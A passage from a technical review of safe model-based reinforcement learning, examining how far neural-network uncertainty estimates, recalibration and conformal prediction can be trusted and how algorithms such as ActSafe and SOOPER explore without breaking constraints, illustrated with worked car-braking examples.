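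But as with the ditch, worst-case cost doesn't protect against a hazard that is missing from the data, so LAMBDA might drive across an icy patch in the car park. MUARL and the latent safety filter of Seo and colleagues restrict uncertainty as well as predicted harm, so they could keep the car out of the car park, but only if their networks assign it high uncertainty.

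## How far can neural-network uncertainty estimates be trusted?

Close to the training data, neural-network uncertainty estimates often show which of two predictions is more likely to be wrong. They are less reliable for measuring how wrong a prediction is, and they can be low in situations the data never covered. A pessimistic agent needs wide error bars wherever its model is badly wrong, because even one that is too narrow can cause the agent to miss a potential crash. Error bars that are too wide only make it overcautious.

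An uncertainty estimate can rank errors correctly and still have the wrong scale. If errors follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, 68% of them are smaller than σ. If the real errors are five times as large everywhere, the predictions with the largest σ still have the largest errors, but only 16% of errors are smaller than σ, and the agent needs a β of 10 to get the protection it expected from a β of 2. Correct ranking is enough for a rule such as "avoid the most uncertain tenth of actions", but calculating a worst-case cost also requires the right scale.

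### Five networks that agree and are wrong

Suppose a car's tyres can produce at most 8 m/s² of sideways acceleration, and the car slides if a bend requires more. The training data come from a cautious driver who never exceeded 5 m/s², so the car followed the steering in every recorded bend. The agent now considers taking a bend with a radius of 48 m at 24 m/s, which requires 24²/48 = 12 m/s².

Five networks predict that the car will achieve 11.8, 11.9, 12.0, 12.1 and 12.2 m/s². The predictions have a standard deviation of 0.14, so with β = 2 the plausible set runs from 11.7 to 12.3. The true value is 8, about 28 standard deviations below the mean. After one second, the car is about 2 m outside its planned path.

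The networks started from different random weights and trained on different resamples, but they have the same architecture and none of their data contain a slide. Networks built from ReLU units, the most common kind, tend to continue in straight lines beyond their data, so all five extend the same trend. For any ensemble, the following holds exactly:

average squared error of the members = (error of their mean)² + variance among them

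Here that is 16 + 0.02, and disagreement measures only the 0.02. Fifty networks would measure the same small variance more precisely.

A missing state variable causes a different failure because its effect looks like noise, as with the hot brakes. Suppose a truck brakes at 6 m/s² when empty and 4 m/s² when loaded, but the model has no input for the load. If half the data come from each condition, all five networks predict a mean of about 5 with a noise standard deviation of 1, and their predictions may differ by only 0.1. UPSi, the ensemble-based safety filter, would then compute a certainty of 1/(1 + 0.01) = 0.99, well above its thresholds.

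The error grows over a rollout. The truck takes about four seconds to stop from 20 m/s, or 40 steps at ten decisions per second. The model draws new noise at each step, and most of it cancels out, so the predicted stopping distance is 40 m with a standard deviation of about 1.5 m, but a loaded truck always needs 50 m.

World models add another source of shared error, because the encoder may discard important information. If it compresses a puddle and a patch of dark asphalt into the same state, every predictor receives the same input and none can tell that the road is wet. The ensemble in UNISafe, the camera-based filter of Seo and colleagues, has this limitation because all its members train on states from one pretrained encoder. Agreement between latent predictors indicates that they have learned the transitions between compressed states, but they can agree even when the encoder has left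 out something important about the real environment. Berger and colleagues point out that researchers typically take agreement as evidence that the model matches that environment too.

*Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable* (2026) distinguishes errors in the encoder, dynamics and decoder, and proposes a way to predict each from the existing world model. An ensemble of latent predictors covers only dynamics errors.

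### Ensembles, SWAG, dropout and evidential networks

The main alternatives to ensembles need less computation, but each has its own weakness:

| Method | Where the spread comes from | Network passes per prediction | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble | Separately trained networks | One per network | Members share data and architecture |
| SWAG | Weights sampled around one trained network | One per sample | Explores only one solution, and the spread depends on training settings |
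| Dropout | Units switched off at random | One per sample | Spread need not shrink with more data |
| Evidential network | Extra outputs of a single network | One | Data do not determine the epistemic part |

SWAG, which LAMBDA uses, estimates uncertainty from how the weights move late in training. Near a solution, the variance of this movement is roughly proportional to the learning rate, which sets the size of the training steps. Doubling the learning rate would therefore widen the error bars by about 40%, even though the agent has learned nothing new about its environment. SWAG also samples weights only from around one solution, whereas separately trained networks can reach different ones.

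Dropout, which randomly switches off units in a network, was originally a way to prevent overfitting. Leaving it on during prediction gives a different answer each time, and the spread of those answers is used as the uncertainty estimate. Ian Osband objected in 2016 that, at a fixed dropout rate, this spread does not shrink as the network learns from more data. Suppose 100 units each contribute 0.05 to a predicted braking rate of 5 m/s², and each has a 10% chance of being switched off, with the others scaled up to compensate. The standard deviation is 0.17 m/s², whether the network learned from a hundred stops or a million. Some versions learn the dropout rate from data, which reduces the problem.

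The criticism of evidential networks is more fundamental. In the common version described earlier, the epistemic variance is the noise variance divided by a learned count ν. Training rewards the network for giving high probability to the observed outcomes. That probability depends on the total:

total variance = noise variance × (1 + 1/ν)

A noise variance of 0.25 with ν = 25 and a noise variance of 0.13 with ν = 1 both give a total variance of 0.26, but the epistemic standard deviation is 0.1 in the first case and 0.36 in the second. If the network's remaining output is the same, the two predicted distributions are identical, so no amount of data can distinguish them. The split between noise and epistemic variance therefore depends on an extra term in the training objective, which a person chooses.

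Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman generalised this argument in *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation* (2022), showing that minimising a loss on observed outcomes does not train a network to represent its epistemic uncertainty faithfully.

Evidential estimates may still be good enough for an agent that only needs to recognise unfamiliar situations, even if they do not separate the two kinds of uncertainty correctly. Meinert, Gawlikowski and Lavin (2023), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Evidential Regression*, analysed the ambiguity between the two kinds and concluded that the method is a useful heuristic rather than an exact measure. In the car experiment in *Evidential Latent World Models for Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, MUARL's evidential network recognised unfamiliar situations better than an ensemble did. However, a worst-case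 cost requires error bars of the right width, which good detection does not provide.

### Tests against true model error

The best-known early test, *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia and colleagues, 2019), compared ensembles, dropout and other methods on classification tasks, including images with increasing blur, noise and other corruption. Every method's uncertainty estimates got worse as the corruption increased, and good calibration on ordinary test images did not ensure good calibration on corrupted ones. Ensembles held up best overall.

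*UNIQ* (2026), which introduces a method for learning from recorded data, gives a favourable account of these results. It describes ensemble disagreement as low on familiar inputs and high on unfamiliar ones, but adds that its scale depends on the task. A threshold that works for one robot may therefore fail for another, even if higher disagreement usually means larger error for both.

Cong Lu and colleagues ran a more relevant test in *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2021). They compared common uncertainty penalties with the true dynamics error along model rollouts, where the inputs come from the model's own predictions. In a rollout with Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, ensemble variance followed the true error most closely. Longer rollouts with larger penalties usually improved performance.

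Lu and colleagues also found that the penalties correlated more strongly with dynamics error than with distance from the data, and could be low even for inputs far from the data. Low penalties there are useful when the dynamics are simple enough to extrapolate. For example, a car that has learned to drive in one empty car park can probably drive in another. In the tyre example, however, the networks' estimated uncertainty is also low far from the data, but their predictions are wrong.

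More recent measurements show that uncertainty estimates can stop ranking prediction errors correctly when the test data changes. *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (2026) compared the disagreement among five copies of a world model with the error in their predicted future features. The correlation was 0.678 when the test data came from a policy performing the task, but 0.027 with random actions, too low to show any relationship. A follow-up experiment varied the starting situation and the later actions separately, and found that disagreement became a worse guide to error when either was more unusual.

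The predicted futures were also more alike than the real ones and drifted towards the training data. A world model can turn an unfamiliar situation into a familiar-looking internal state, so Seo and colleagues measure uncertainty about the transition as well as whether the predicted state looks unusual. In *The Intervention Gap*, combining disagreement with a score for closeness to the training data ranked errors better than disagreement alone. This combination could catch the sliding car, because no recorded bend required 12 m/s², but it would make the agent less likely to enter a new car park. These results cover only one family of models, tested with random actions rather than actions chosen by a planner.

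*Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (2026) compared a robotic world model's predicted uncertainty with its actual errors over rollouts of 368 steps. The model's developers had used it to train policies for real four-legged and humanoid robots from recorded data. Predicted uncertainty tended to be higher where errors were larger, but its size did not match the size of the errors. Even the ranking was hard to establish from a few recordings. With only four independent trajectories, one-step disagreement ranked errors correctly in 23 of 45 state variables, about as often as chance.

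The paper also distinguishes rollouts of the ensemble's mean prediction, which the developers' released evaluation uses, from rollouts of each network separately. The five braking estimates from the first section disagree by 0.5 m/s², so their predicted speeds differ by only 0.05 m/s after one step of 0.1 seconds. The measured disagreement stays at 0.05 m/s if every network restarts from the mean prediction at each step, but reaches 2 m/s after four seconds if each network continues from its own prediction. An agent that follows only the mean can therefore miss most of the uncertainty in a long plan.

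Papers on safe agents seldom test uncertainty this directly. Wendl and colleagues write that ensemble disagreement gave reliable uncertainty estimates in practice. Their evidence is that their agent, SOOPER, stayed within its cost budget. SOOPER adds λσ to the predicted cost of each step, and their theorem gives a formula for λ:

λ = C · γ/(1 − γ) · (1 + √n)β/s

C is usually the largest possible cost per step, n is the number of state variables, and s is the standard deviation of the noise. With C = 1, γ = 0.99, n = 4, β = 2 and s = 0.1, λ is 5,940. A disagreement of 0.001 would add almost 6 to the cost of every step, so the agent would hardly ever leave its cautious backup policy.

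Wendl and colleagues varied λ on a simulated cart-pole and found that larger values made the agent satisfy its constraint more consistently. But a λ ten times larger compensates exactly for a σ ten times too small, so the result shows only that the product λσ was large enough on the paths the agent took, not that σ was accurate. In another test, SOOPER remained safe when they added random disturbances of up to 0.25 to actions that range from −1 to 1. This is good evidence for the safety of the whole system, including its conservative backup policy, but the test didn't compare σ with the model's errors.

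The 100,000 simulations in the UPSi paper similarly did not test whether the certainty measure could detect an inaccurate model, because Frauenknecht and colleagues trained an accurate model on 30,000 rollouts and assumed that the whole path lay in the certain region. They chose the certainty thresholds for the filtering experiments by trying different values on each task, so those experiments don't show that a threshold can be set safely in advance.

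### How planning undermines calibration

All these measures average over some set of test inputs, but a planner does not choose its actions at random from that set. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, gives the usual penalised reward for learning from recorded data:

r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) − λu(s, a)

where u is the model's uncertainty. The penalty steers the agent away from errors that the ensemble detects. The errors that remain attractive are those with high predicted reward, low predicted cost and low disagreement, which are exactly the ones the ensemble misses.

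Suppose 1,000 candidate actions include 10 for which the networks agree on a badly wrong prediction. The error bars then contain the truth for 99% of the candidates. Of the 990 other actions, 2% look fast, safe and certain, or about 20. Of the 10 badly predicted actions, half do, because the model has missed the hazard that would make them look dangerous. The planner therefore has about 25 acceptable actions, of which 5 are badly predicted:

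P(wrong | accepted) = P(wrong) × P(accepted | wrong) / P(accepted) = 0.01 × 0.5 / 0.025 = 20%

Coverage has fallen from 99% to 80% before the planner compares the accepted actions. If the badly predicted actions also have the highest predicted reward, the planner will choose one every time. In the tyre example, the model predicts that the car can take any bend at any speed, so the planner picks the speeds at which the real car slides. The same model could still be almost perfectly calibrated on the cautious driver's data.

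*Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey, notes that good calibration on average does not guarantee good calibration in the rare cases that matter for safety. It recommends measuring how coverage, disagreement and predicted cost change as a rollout gets longer, instead of reporting only one-step averages. For a safe agent, these measurements should also use the actions its planner chooses. But collecting such data can cause accidents, and the next policy may choose different actions.

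### Which uses the evidence supports

The evidence best supports using disagreement to rank predictions near the training data. Ranking does not require accurate error bars, as a test with image classifiers also shows. *ODP-Bench* (2025) used agreement between classifiers to predict their performance on unfamiliar images. The rank correlation was 0.979 on one data set and 0.926 on another, although calibration was much worse on the first. For dynamics models, the correlation of 0.027 under random actions is a strong reason not to rely on the ranking far from the data.

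Disagreement is also reasonable to use for deciding when to stop a simulated rollout. If the agent stops too early, it loses some training data. If it stops too late, it trains on some false predictions, but a separate safety filter can still block the resulting actions. Results from Lu and colleagues and from the rollout methods described earlier suggest that this use improves learning even when the scale of the disagreement is only roughly right.

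Using uncertainty to trigger a backup policy is riskier, because a missed warning can lead directly to an accident. SOOPER's race car and UNISafe's robot arm show that it can work, but in simulation UNISafe reduced failures without eliminating them. Such a trigger is therefore useful as an additional safeguard if the backup policy is safe in the situation where it takes over. It cannot replace a known speed limit or a distance sensor, which would still work if all five networks were wrong.

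Neural-network uncertainty estimates do not yet support certifying actions as safe. A certificate needs error bars that hold for every state the agent might reach and every action it might take, and even a perfect test result does not show this. If none of 1,000 independent test predictions falls outside its error bar, the true failure rate could still be about 0.3% (the upper 95% confidence limit). At that rate, a car making 500 decisions per lap would have a 78% chance of at least one failed error bar each lap, if failures were independent. Not every failure would cause a crash, but the calculation also assumes the planner chooses actions like those in the test.

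## Can recalibration and conformal prediction repair the estimates?

Recalibration and conformal prediction can correct error bars that are too narrow or too wide by comparing a model's predictions with held-out data. The correction holds as long as the agent keeps meeting situations like those in the data. Neither method can detect errors in kinds of situations that the held-out data lack, and an agent keeps entering such situations as it improves its policy.

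### Recalibrating a model

*Accurate Uncertainties for Deep Learning Using Calibrated Regression* (Kuleshov, Fenner and Ermon, 2018) gives a simple procedure for recalibrating any model that predicts a whole distribution. For each held-out example, the procedure records the quantile of the predicted distribution where the true outcome fell. If the model is calibrated, 95% of outcomes fall below its predicted 95% quantile. If only 80% do, the procedure relabels that point as the 80% quantile and places the 95% quantile further out. To make this correction at every quantile, it fits an increasing curve R from predicted probabilities to observed frequencies and replaces each predicted probability p with R(p). With enough independent data from one distribution, the corrected model is calibrated.

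Recalibration reduced the calibration error of a dropout network on all eight standard data sets tested, to below that of a five-network ensemble. It slightly increased the error of a linear model on two of them. Kuleshov and colleagues advise fitting R on separate data, but they fitted it on the training data in their own experiments because they saw no significant overfitting.

A year later, *Calibrated Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Kuleshov and colleagues, 2019) added this step to the model-based loop. After each round of experience, the agent sets some data aside, trains its model on the rest, and recalibrates the model before planning again. On half-cheetah, a simulated running robot, a recalibrated ensemble came close to the best reward after about 180,000 steps, using half as many samples as the previous leading method.

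In a simulated supermarket, recalibration cut the total of wasted and out-of-stock units by 18%, from 20,506 to 16,793, although the paper's text gives the reduction as 14%. Waste alone more than doubled, from 3,148 to 7,466 units, so recalibration could have caused an agent to exceed a limit on waste. None of these tasks had a safety constraint. Malik and colleagues note only that an agent is more likely to fail if it relies on a miscalibrated 90% region.

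Recalibration applies the same curve R in every state. It can therefore correct a σ that is five times too small everywhere, but not one that is right on straight roads and far too small in bends.

### Split conformal prediction

Recalibration becomes exact only with unlimited data. Split conformal prediction gives a guarantee for a finite number n of calibration points, and it works with any model:

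1. Train the model on one part of the data and keep n other points for calibration.
2. Give each calibration point a score, such as its prediction error |y − μ(x)|.
3. Choose an allowed miss rate α, and let q be the k-th smallest score, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up. If k is greater than n, q is infinite.
4. For a new input x, predict the interval μ(x) ± q.

Dividing each error by σ(x) in step 2 gives the interval μ(x) ± qσ(x), so q replaces β. If real errors are five times as large as σ implies, q is about 10 instead of 2.

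The proof assumes only that the calibration points and the new point are exchangeable, meaning that every order of the n + 1 points is equally likely. Independent draws from a single distribution meet this condition. The new point's score is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to n + 1 (ties can only raise the probability of coverage). The interval contains the true outcome exactly when that rank is at most k, which has probability k/(n + 1). Since k is at least (n + 1)(1 − α), the probability is at least 1 − α. This guarantee holds even if the model is badly wrong, but q is then large.

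For 95% coverage, 19 points are enough, because k is then 19 and q is the largest score. With 18 points, k would still be 19, so the interval would be infinite. Suppose a car's model predicts braking of 5 m/s², and its largest error in 19 held-out stops was 0.9 m/s². The interval runs from 4.1 to 5.9 m/s². At 4.1 m/s², stopping from 20 m/s takes 49 m, so the car should start braking at least that far from the wall.

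The 95% coverage is an average over possible calibration sets as well as new stops. With only 19 independent calibration stops, there is a 13.5% chance that the interval's real coverage is below 90%.

A plan of 20 steps needs more data. If a designer splits the 5% equally over the steps, each interval may miss only 0.25% of the time. Guaranteeing that takes at least 399 scores for each step. Steps within one run depend on each other, so the scores for a given step have to come from separate runs. An episode of 1,000 steps needs at least 19,999 runs.

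### What a new policy does to the guarantee

Exchangeability fails when the agent changes its policy, because the new policy visits different states. In the earlier tyre example, five networks trained on a cautious driver's data were wrong by 4 m/s² in a fast bend. Calibration data from the same driver contain only gentler bends, which the networks predict well, so the scores are small, perhaps 0.1 m/s². More such data would only strengthen the support for an error bound of 0.1 m/s². Giving more weight to calibration points that resemble the new policy's states can correct a moderate shift, but this driver's data contain no such points. To collect some, the agent would have to take the fast bend without a reliable estimate of whether it is safe.

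Coverage can also be too low where it matters even if the policy never changes. If 95% of a route is straight and 5% is bends, intervals that always contain the true outcome on the straights and never in the bends have 95% coverage. Kuleshov and colleagues give the extreme case of a forecast that ignores its input and always predicts the overall distribution of outcomes, which is perfectly calibrated but useless. An engineer can calibrate bends separately, using at least 19 of them, but must know in advance which situations are dangerous and have data from them.

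### Scoring whole runs

Giving each calibration run a single score, such as its largest prediction error at any step, can avoid splitting the allowed error rate over time steps. Then 19 runs are enough for 95% coverage of a whole run, whether it has 20 steps or 1,000. The intervals are wider for longer runs, because the largest of 1,000 errors is usually greater than the largest of 20.

This also removes the need for exchangeable steps, but the runs themselves must still be exchangeable. In *Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction*, Lindemann, Cleaveland and colleagues (2023) study a robot moving among agents such as pedestrians, and treat the agents' paths as draws from one unknown distribution. This is reasonable if pedestrians ignore the robot, but if they step aside when it approaches, a new robot policy changes the distribution of their paths.

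UNISafe, the camera-based safety filter, sets its uncertainty threshold ε using scores for whole runs. Suppose the designers have 99 calibration runs of 200 steps each. They allow 5% of the steps in a run to exceed ε, and 5% of runs to break that limit. They score each run by the uncertainty that only 5% of its steps exceed, and set ε to the 95th smallest of the 99 scores. With probability at least 95%, a new run from the same distribution will have at most 10 of its 200 steps above ε.

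This limits false alarms in familiar situations, but not how often the filter misses unfamiliar dangers, since the calibration runs contain no examples of them. Seo and colleagues claim a statistical guarantee only for this component, not for the safety of the whole filter.

### Adjusting the intervals during operation

Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès proposed adaptive conformal prediction in 2021 for data whose distribution changes. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Motion Planning among Dynamic Agents* (Dixit, Lindemann and colleagues, 2022) applies it to motion planning. *Safe POMDP Online Planning among Dynamic Agents via Adaptive Conformal Prediction* (2024) uses the resulting prediction regions to block unsafe actions while the robot plans.

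At step t, the agent sets q to the (1 − α_t) quantile of its past scores. It then observes whether the interval missed the outcome (e_t = 1) or not (e_t = 0), and updates:

α_{t+1} = α_t + η(α − e_t)

Here α is the target miss rate and η sets the size of the correction. A miss lowers α_t, which widens the next interval. Once α_t is zero or less, the interval is infinite and cannot miss, so α_t never falls below −η. Adding up the updates over T steps gives:

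number of misses = αT + (α_1 − α_{T+1})/η ≤ αT + α_1/η + 1

With α and α_1 at 0.02, η at 0.05 and 1,000 steps, there can be at most 21 misses. This bound holds for any sequence of data, even if the policy changes at every step.

However, the proof depends on the infinite intervals. In this example, one miss at the start lowers α_t from 0.02 to −0.029, and the intervals then stay infinite for 30 steps. During that time the agent cannot certify any action, and if it uses a finite interval anyway, the bound no longer applies. With η at 0.005, the intervals stay finite after a single miss, but five misses in a row become possible. The bound also does not control where the misses occur, so all 21 could be in fast bends.

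### Limiting the number of unsafe trials

SafeOpt, the algorithm that searches for good settings without trying unsafe ones, needs a correct bound on the RKHS norm. *Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction* (Zhang, Park and Simeone, 2023) removes this requirement by accepting some unsafe trials. Its algorithm, SAFE-BOCP, keeps the share of unsafe trials in a run of T within a target α. It uses SafeOpt's Gaussian process but adjusts β after each trial.

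The algorithm keeps a number Δ, which rises after an unsafe trial and falls after a safe one. It chooses β so that a normal variable lies within β standard deviations of its mean with probability Δ. At Δ = 0 or below, β is 0 and the algorithm uses only the GP's mean. At Δ = 1 or above, β is infinite, and the algorithm may try only settings that the user already knows to be safe.

Suppose a user allows 15 unsafe trials in 50, with Δ starting at 0 and an update rate of 2. An unsafe first trial raises Δ to 1.45, so the next trial has to use a known safe setting. That lowers Δ to 0.90, and β becomes 1.64. Because the algorithm can always use a known safe setting, Δ stays bounded, which limits the number of unsafe trials. For noisy safety measurements, a second version of the algorithm counts any score below a positive threshold as unsafe, and the limit then holds with a chosen probability.

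A user would want this protection when the GP kernel is too smooth or too rough for the true function. Zhang and colleagues tested this case over 50 trials by giving the GP the wrong length scale and setting a target of at most 30% unsafe trials. SAFE-BOCP met the target and reached 97.5% of the best possible value by trial 20. SafeOpt reached 94.5% by trial 25, and by then more than 30% of its trials had been unsafe. In a separate test with the correct kernel and norm, SafeOpt had no unsafe trials and found settings almost as good as SAFE-BOCP's, so a user who knows the correct kernel and norm has little reason to accept violations.

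Zhang and colleagues call the guarantee assumption-free, but it requires at least one setting known to be safe. It also cannot hold for a limit below one unsafe trial per run, because any finite β may be too small the first time. Returning to the safe setting is easy when each trial starts afresh, as in tuning a controller, but a car that is already sliding cannot return to a straight road at the next step.

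### Which guarantees cover a single run

| Method | What the guarantee limits | Applies to | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalibration | Share of outcomes beyond each predicted quantile | Long-run frequency | Unlimited data from one distribution |
| Split conformal | Chance that the next interval misses | A single prediction | Exchangeable points |
| Conformal with one score per run | Chance of any miss in the next run | A single run | Exchangeable runs |
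| UNISafe's threshold | Chance of too many false alarms in the next run | A single run | Exchangeable runs |
| Adaptive conformal | Share of intervals that miss | Long-run frequency | Infinite intervals when needed |
| SAFE-BOCP | Share of unsafe trials | Frequency over T trials | A known safe setting |

The guarantees for a single prediction or run all require new data to resemble the calibration data. The guarantees that still hold when the policy changes limit only how often errors occur. That may be enough for a film recommender, one of Zhang and colleagues' test cases, but not for a robot that would be destroyed by its first crash.

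### A barrier with an adaptive margin

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Certifiable Safe Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Control-Affine Dynamics Approximation*, use adaptive conformal prediction in a safety filter. The filter relies on a control barrier function h, which is at least 0 in safe states and negative elsewhere. At every step the next state must satisfy:

h(x_{t+1}) ≥ (1 − c)·h(x_t)

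where c is between 0 and 1. If h starts at or above 0, it can then never become negative. For the car approaching a wall, h can be the distance to the wall minus the stopping distance. With c = 0.7, the value used in the experiments, a car with 10 m to spare must still have at least 3 m to spare after the next step.

The true next state is unknown, so the filter requires the predicted h to exceed this limit by a margin q. Adaptive conformal prediction sets q from past errors in predicting h. If q is 0.7 m, the car's predicted reserve must be at least 3.7 m. Once the reserve is under 1 m, the car has to increase it, which may be impossible. The algorithm has no backup policy for such cases.

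The learned model is control-affine, meaning that for a given state, the next state depends linearly on the action. This makes it easy to find the nearest action that meets the barrier condition. On a cart-pole, the search took 0.38 milliseconds, compared with 2.51 for a model without this structure.

Zhou and colleagues state that the barrier condition holds with probability at least 1 − α at each step. But their proof relies on adaptive conformal prediction, which limits only the share of misses over many steps. Split conformal prediction would give a probability for each step, but it needs exchangeable data, and they note that a robot that keeps learning can easily violate this assumption. The theorem therefore does not certify any single step, let alone a whole run.

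In the simulations, the agent had a physical model with wrong parameters, such as a cart mass of 1.5 instead of 1.0. The target α was 2%. The quadrotor simulation also included wind. The table shows the share of 100 runs in which h stayed positive throughout training.

| | Cart-pole | Quadrotor |
|---|---|---|
| Learning without a safety filter | 0% | 0% |
| Barrier without a margin | 19% | 0% |
| Barrier with the adaptive margin | 100% | 98% |

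The 2% target applies to steps, but the table reports results by run, so the 98% figure doesn't test whether the method meets its target, although Zhou and colleagues present these results as evidence that it does. A missed interval also isn't necessarily a violation, because h can fall faster than the barrier condition allows and still be positive.

The margin helped in these simulations, but the results do not show that it had to be adaptive. The value of h is 1 at the centre of the safe set and negative outside it. Without the margin, the lowest value of h averaged −0.013 on the cart-pole and −0.029 on the quadrotor. The experiments did not test a small fixed margin, which might have prevented most of these violations.

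## Can an agent find better behaviour without breaking constraints on the way?

An agent can improve on a cautious policy without breaking its constraints if it starts with safe behaviour and gathers data that prove other behaviour safe. Four recent algorithms, ActSafe, SOOPER, SBSRL and SageDynX, have proofs that they get close to the best policy they can safely reach. They mostly stayed within their constraints while learning in simulation, as did two of them on a small race car. But the proofs depend on error bars that neural networks are not known to provide, and SOOPER's proof appears to leave out part of the risk when outcomes are random.

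### How caution can trap an agent

Pessimism restricts an agent to policies whose highest plausible cost is within the budget, and at first this often excludes the best policy. Suppose a car can reach its goal by two routes. The detour earns a reward of 10 and never requires hard braking. The short route earns 30, but the car must be able to stop from 20 m/s within 45 m. Its true braking deceleration is 5 m/s², so it would stop in 40 m. But the model's estimate ranges from 4 to 6 m/s², and at 4 m/s² the car would need 50 m, so the agent cannot certify the short route as safe.

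The agent could make a few hard practice stops on an empty road, though these would earn no reward. If the stops narrowed the estimated braking deceleration to between 4.6 and 5.4 m/s², the worst-case stopping distance would fall to 43.5 m, and the agent could take the short route.

Agents without constraints often explore through optimism, choosing the policy with the highest reward under any plausible dynamics. Optimism does not help here because the agent may choose only among certified policies, and it already knows that the detour earns 10 and a practice stop earns nothing. It takes the detour every time, never brakes hard, and never learns that the short route is safe. SafeOpt avoids a similar problem by testing low-scoring settings at the edge of its safe set. The four newer algorithms have to explore this way with policies that act over many steps.

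### What the agent has to know at the start

A hovering drone with no information about its motors could hit the ceiling if it increases power, drop to the floor if it reduces power, or do either if it leaves the power unchanged. If every policy is harmful in some environment that the agent considers possible, no algorithm can guarantee a safe first episode. ActSafe, SOOPER and SBSRL therefore start with at least one safe policy, and SageDynX starts in a set of states where a known controller is safe. Engineers can get these starting points from a simulator or recorded data, but they need to know how far either may differ from the real system.

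To explore safely, an agent needs both a safe policy and a way to generalise from actions it has tried to ones it hasn't. Data from gentle braking, for example, can help certify a hard stop only if the effects of the two are related. All four proofs therefore assume that the dynamics are smooth, with a known bound on their RKHS norm, so that data about one action narrow the error bars for similar ones.

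Even then, some good policies may stay out of reach. Suppose a car has to steer around an obstacle and has no room to stop. It can pass safely on the left or on the right, but every steering angle in between leads to a crash. An agent that starts on the left and changes its steering little by little cannot get to the right without trying an angle that crashes. Vignola and colleagues and Prajapat and colleagues therefore promise to match only policies connected to the starting ones by an unbroken chain of safe policies. If the car could stop, stopping would connect the two sides. The required safety margin also matters, because an agent that must keep 20 cm away from everything cannot use a gap that leaves 10 cm to spare. A model that generalises well from the left might still let the agent certify that passing on the right is safe, but the theorems do not guarantee this.

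### ActSafe: explore first, collect reward later

*ActSafe* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2025) splits learning into two phases. In the first, the agent ignores reward. For each episode, it picks the certified policy whose path has the highest total uncertainty, which is the sum of σ over all steps. In the second phase, it maximises reward among the policies it can now certify. The car in the example would practise braking until it could certify the short route, and only then start maximising reward.

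In the theoretical version, a new policy π joins the safe set if some policy π′ already in the set satisfies:

P(π′) + D(π, π′) ≤ d

P(π′) is the pessimistic cost of π′, and D is an upper bound on how much more π could cost than π′, given how much their actions differ. SafeOpt uses a Lipschitz constant in the same way. This bound is extremely conservative because it covers the case where any differing action spoils the rest of the episode. For example, with episodes of 100 steps, a maximum cost of 1 per step, noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 and Lipschitz constants of 1, a policy whose pessimistic cost is 5 below the budget could be used to certify only policies whose actions differ from its own by at most about 0.00005. The practical version drops D and estimates the pessimistic cost of each candidate directly.

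The theorem guarantees, with high probability, that the expected cost stays within the budget in every episode. After enough exploration, the final policy is also nearly as good as the best one in the reachable safe set. But the number of exploratory episodes the theorem requires grows at least as fast as the sixth power of the episode's length, so doubling the length multiplies that number by at least 64. The theorem also gives no guarantee about reward during exploration. If the car practised for 100 episodes, it would give up a reward of 1,000 it could have earned on the detour.

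Using Gaussian processes, ActSafe explored a simulated pendulum and a cart-pole for ten episodes with zero constraint cost. It later earned less reward on both tasks than two unsafe comparison methods, which As and colleagues attribute to its pessimism.

For tasks with camera images, ActSafe uses an ensemble of world models. Since a network with random initial weights cannot predict what is safe, all methods in this comparison first collected 200,000 steps of data, less than 5% of the total, with no safety requirement. Afterwards, over ten repetitions of three Safety Gym tasks, ActSafe violated the constraint much less than LAMBDA, CPO and a version of SafeDreamer, but earned slightly less reward than LAMBDA.

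Exploration mattered most in versions of these tasks that gave no reward for partial progress, where an agent that pursued reward from the start did far worse than ActSafe. On a cart-pole task with similarly sparse rewards, an agent that received a bonus for uncertainty on top of its reward also found a solution, although ActSafe did better.

### SOOPER: act freely while the backup policy is still affordable

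SOOPER, from Wendl and colleagues, does not certify a whole policy before an episode. It lets the learned policy act, and before each action it checks whether:

cost so far + pessimistic cost of taking this action and then following the backup policy < d

The pessimistic cost includes the penalty for model uncertainty described earlier, and the algorithm discounts later costs. If the check fails, the backup policy takes over, and the safety proof assumes that it stays in control until the episode ends.

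Suppose the budget is 10. The car has incurred a cost of 3, and the pessimistic cost of its next action followed by the backup policy is 5. The total is 8, so the car takes the action. Later its cost has reached 5, and the next action would bring it so close to some tyres that the pessimistic cost is 6. The total would be 11, so the backup policy takes over. The car passed its previous check, so it should still be able to finish within the budget. Before the backup policy takes over, the car can visit states that this policy would never enter, provided that the policy could get the car out again at an acceptable cost.

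Between episodes, SOOPER trains its policy on simulated rollouts that end wherever the check would fail. The agent then receives a final reward, a pessimistic estimate of what the backup policy would earn from there. If the backup policy would earn 12, but a wider line around the tyres earns 25 without triggering the switch, the agent learns the wider line. If there is no better line, it learns to accept the switch. The training problem no longer contains a constraint, so standard algorithms can solve it. When Wendl and colleagues let the rollouts continue past the switch, costs remained high because the agent received no signal during training that it was relying on the backup policy.

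SOOPER adds an uncertainty bonus, a weight times σ, to the reward at each step so that the car doesn't always take the detour. If a practice stop has a total uncertainty of 0.5 and the detour has none but earns a reward of 10, the car will choose the practice stop only if the weight is above 20. As the car learns about its brakes, the bonus shrinks and the car goes back to pursuing reward.

Because SOOPER pursues reward and information together, Wendl and colleagues can bound its regret, the total reward it loses during learning compared with the best safe policy. Over N episodes, the regret is at most a constant times

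Γ^(7/2) · √N

where Γ is the maximum information gain. If Γ stayed constant, a hundred times as many episodes would reduce the bound on the average loss per episode by a factor of ten. But Γ also grows with N. Each time it doubles, the bound rises by a factor of 11, and the agent needs 128 times as many episodes to make up for it. The bound therefore describes a long-run trend and does not predict how much reward an agent will lose in its first hundred episodes.

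The theorem also assumes that, from every state, the backup policy incurs no more cost than the best policy. This condition is demanding because a slow, careful driver, for example, may be the safest on a dry road but worse than a racing driver once the car has begun to skid.

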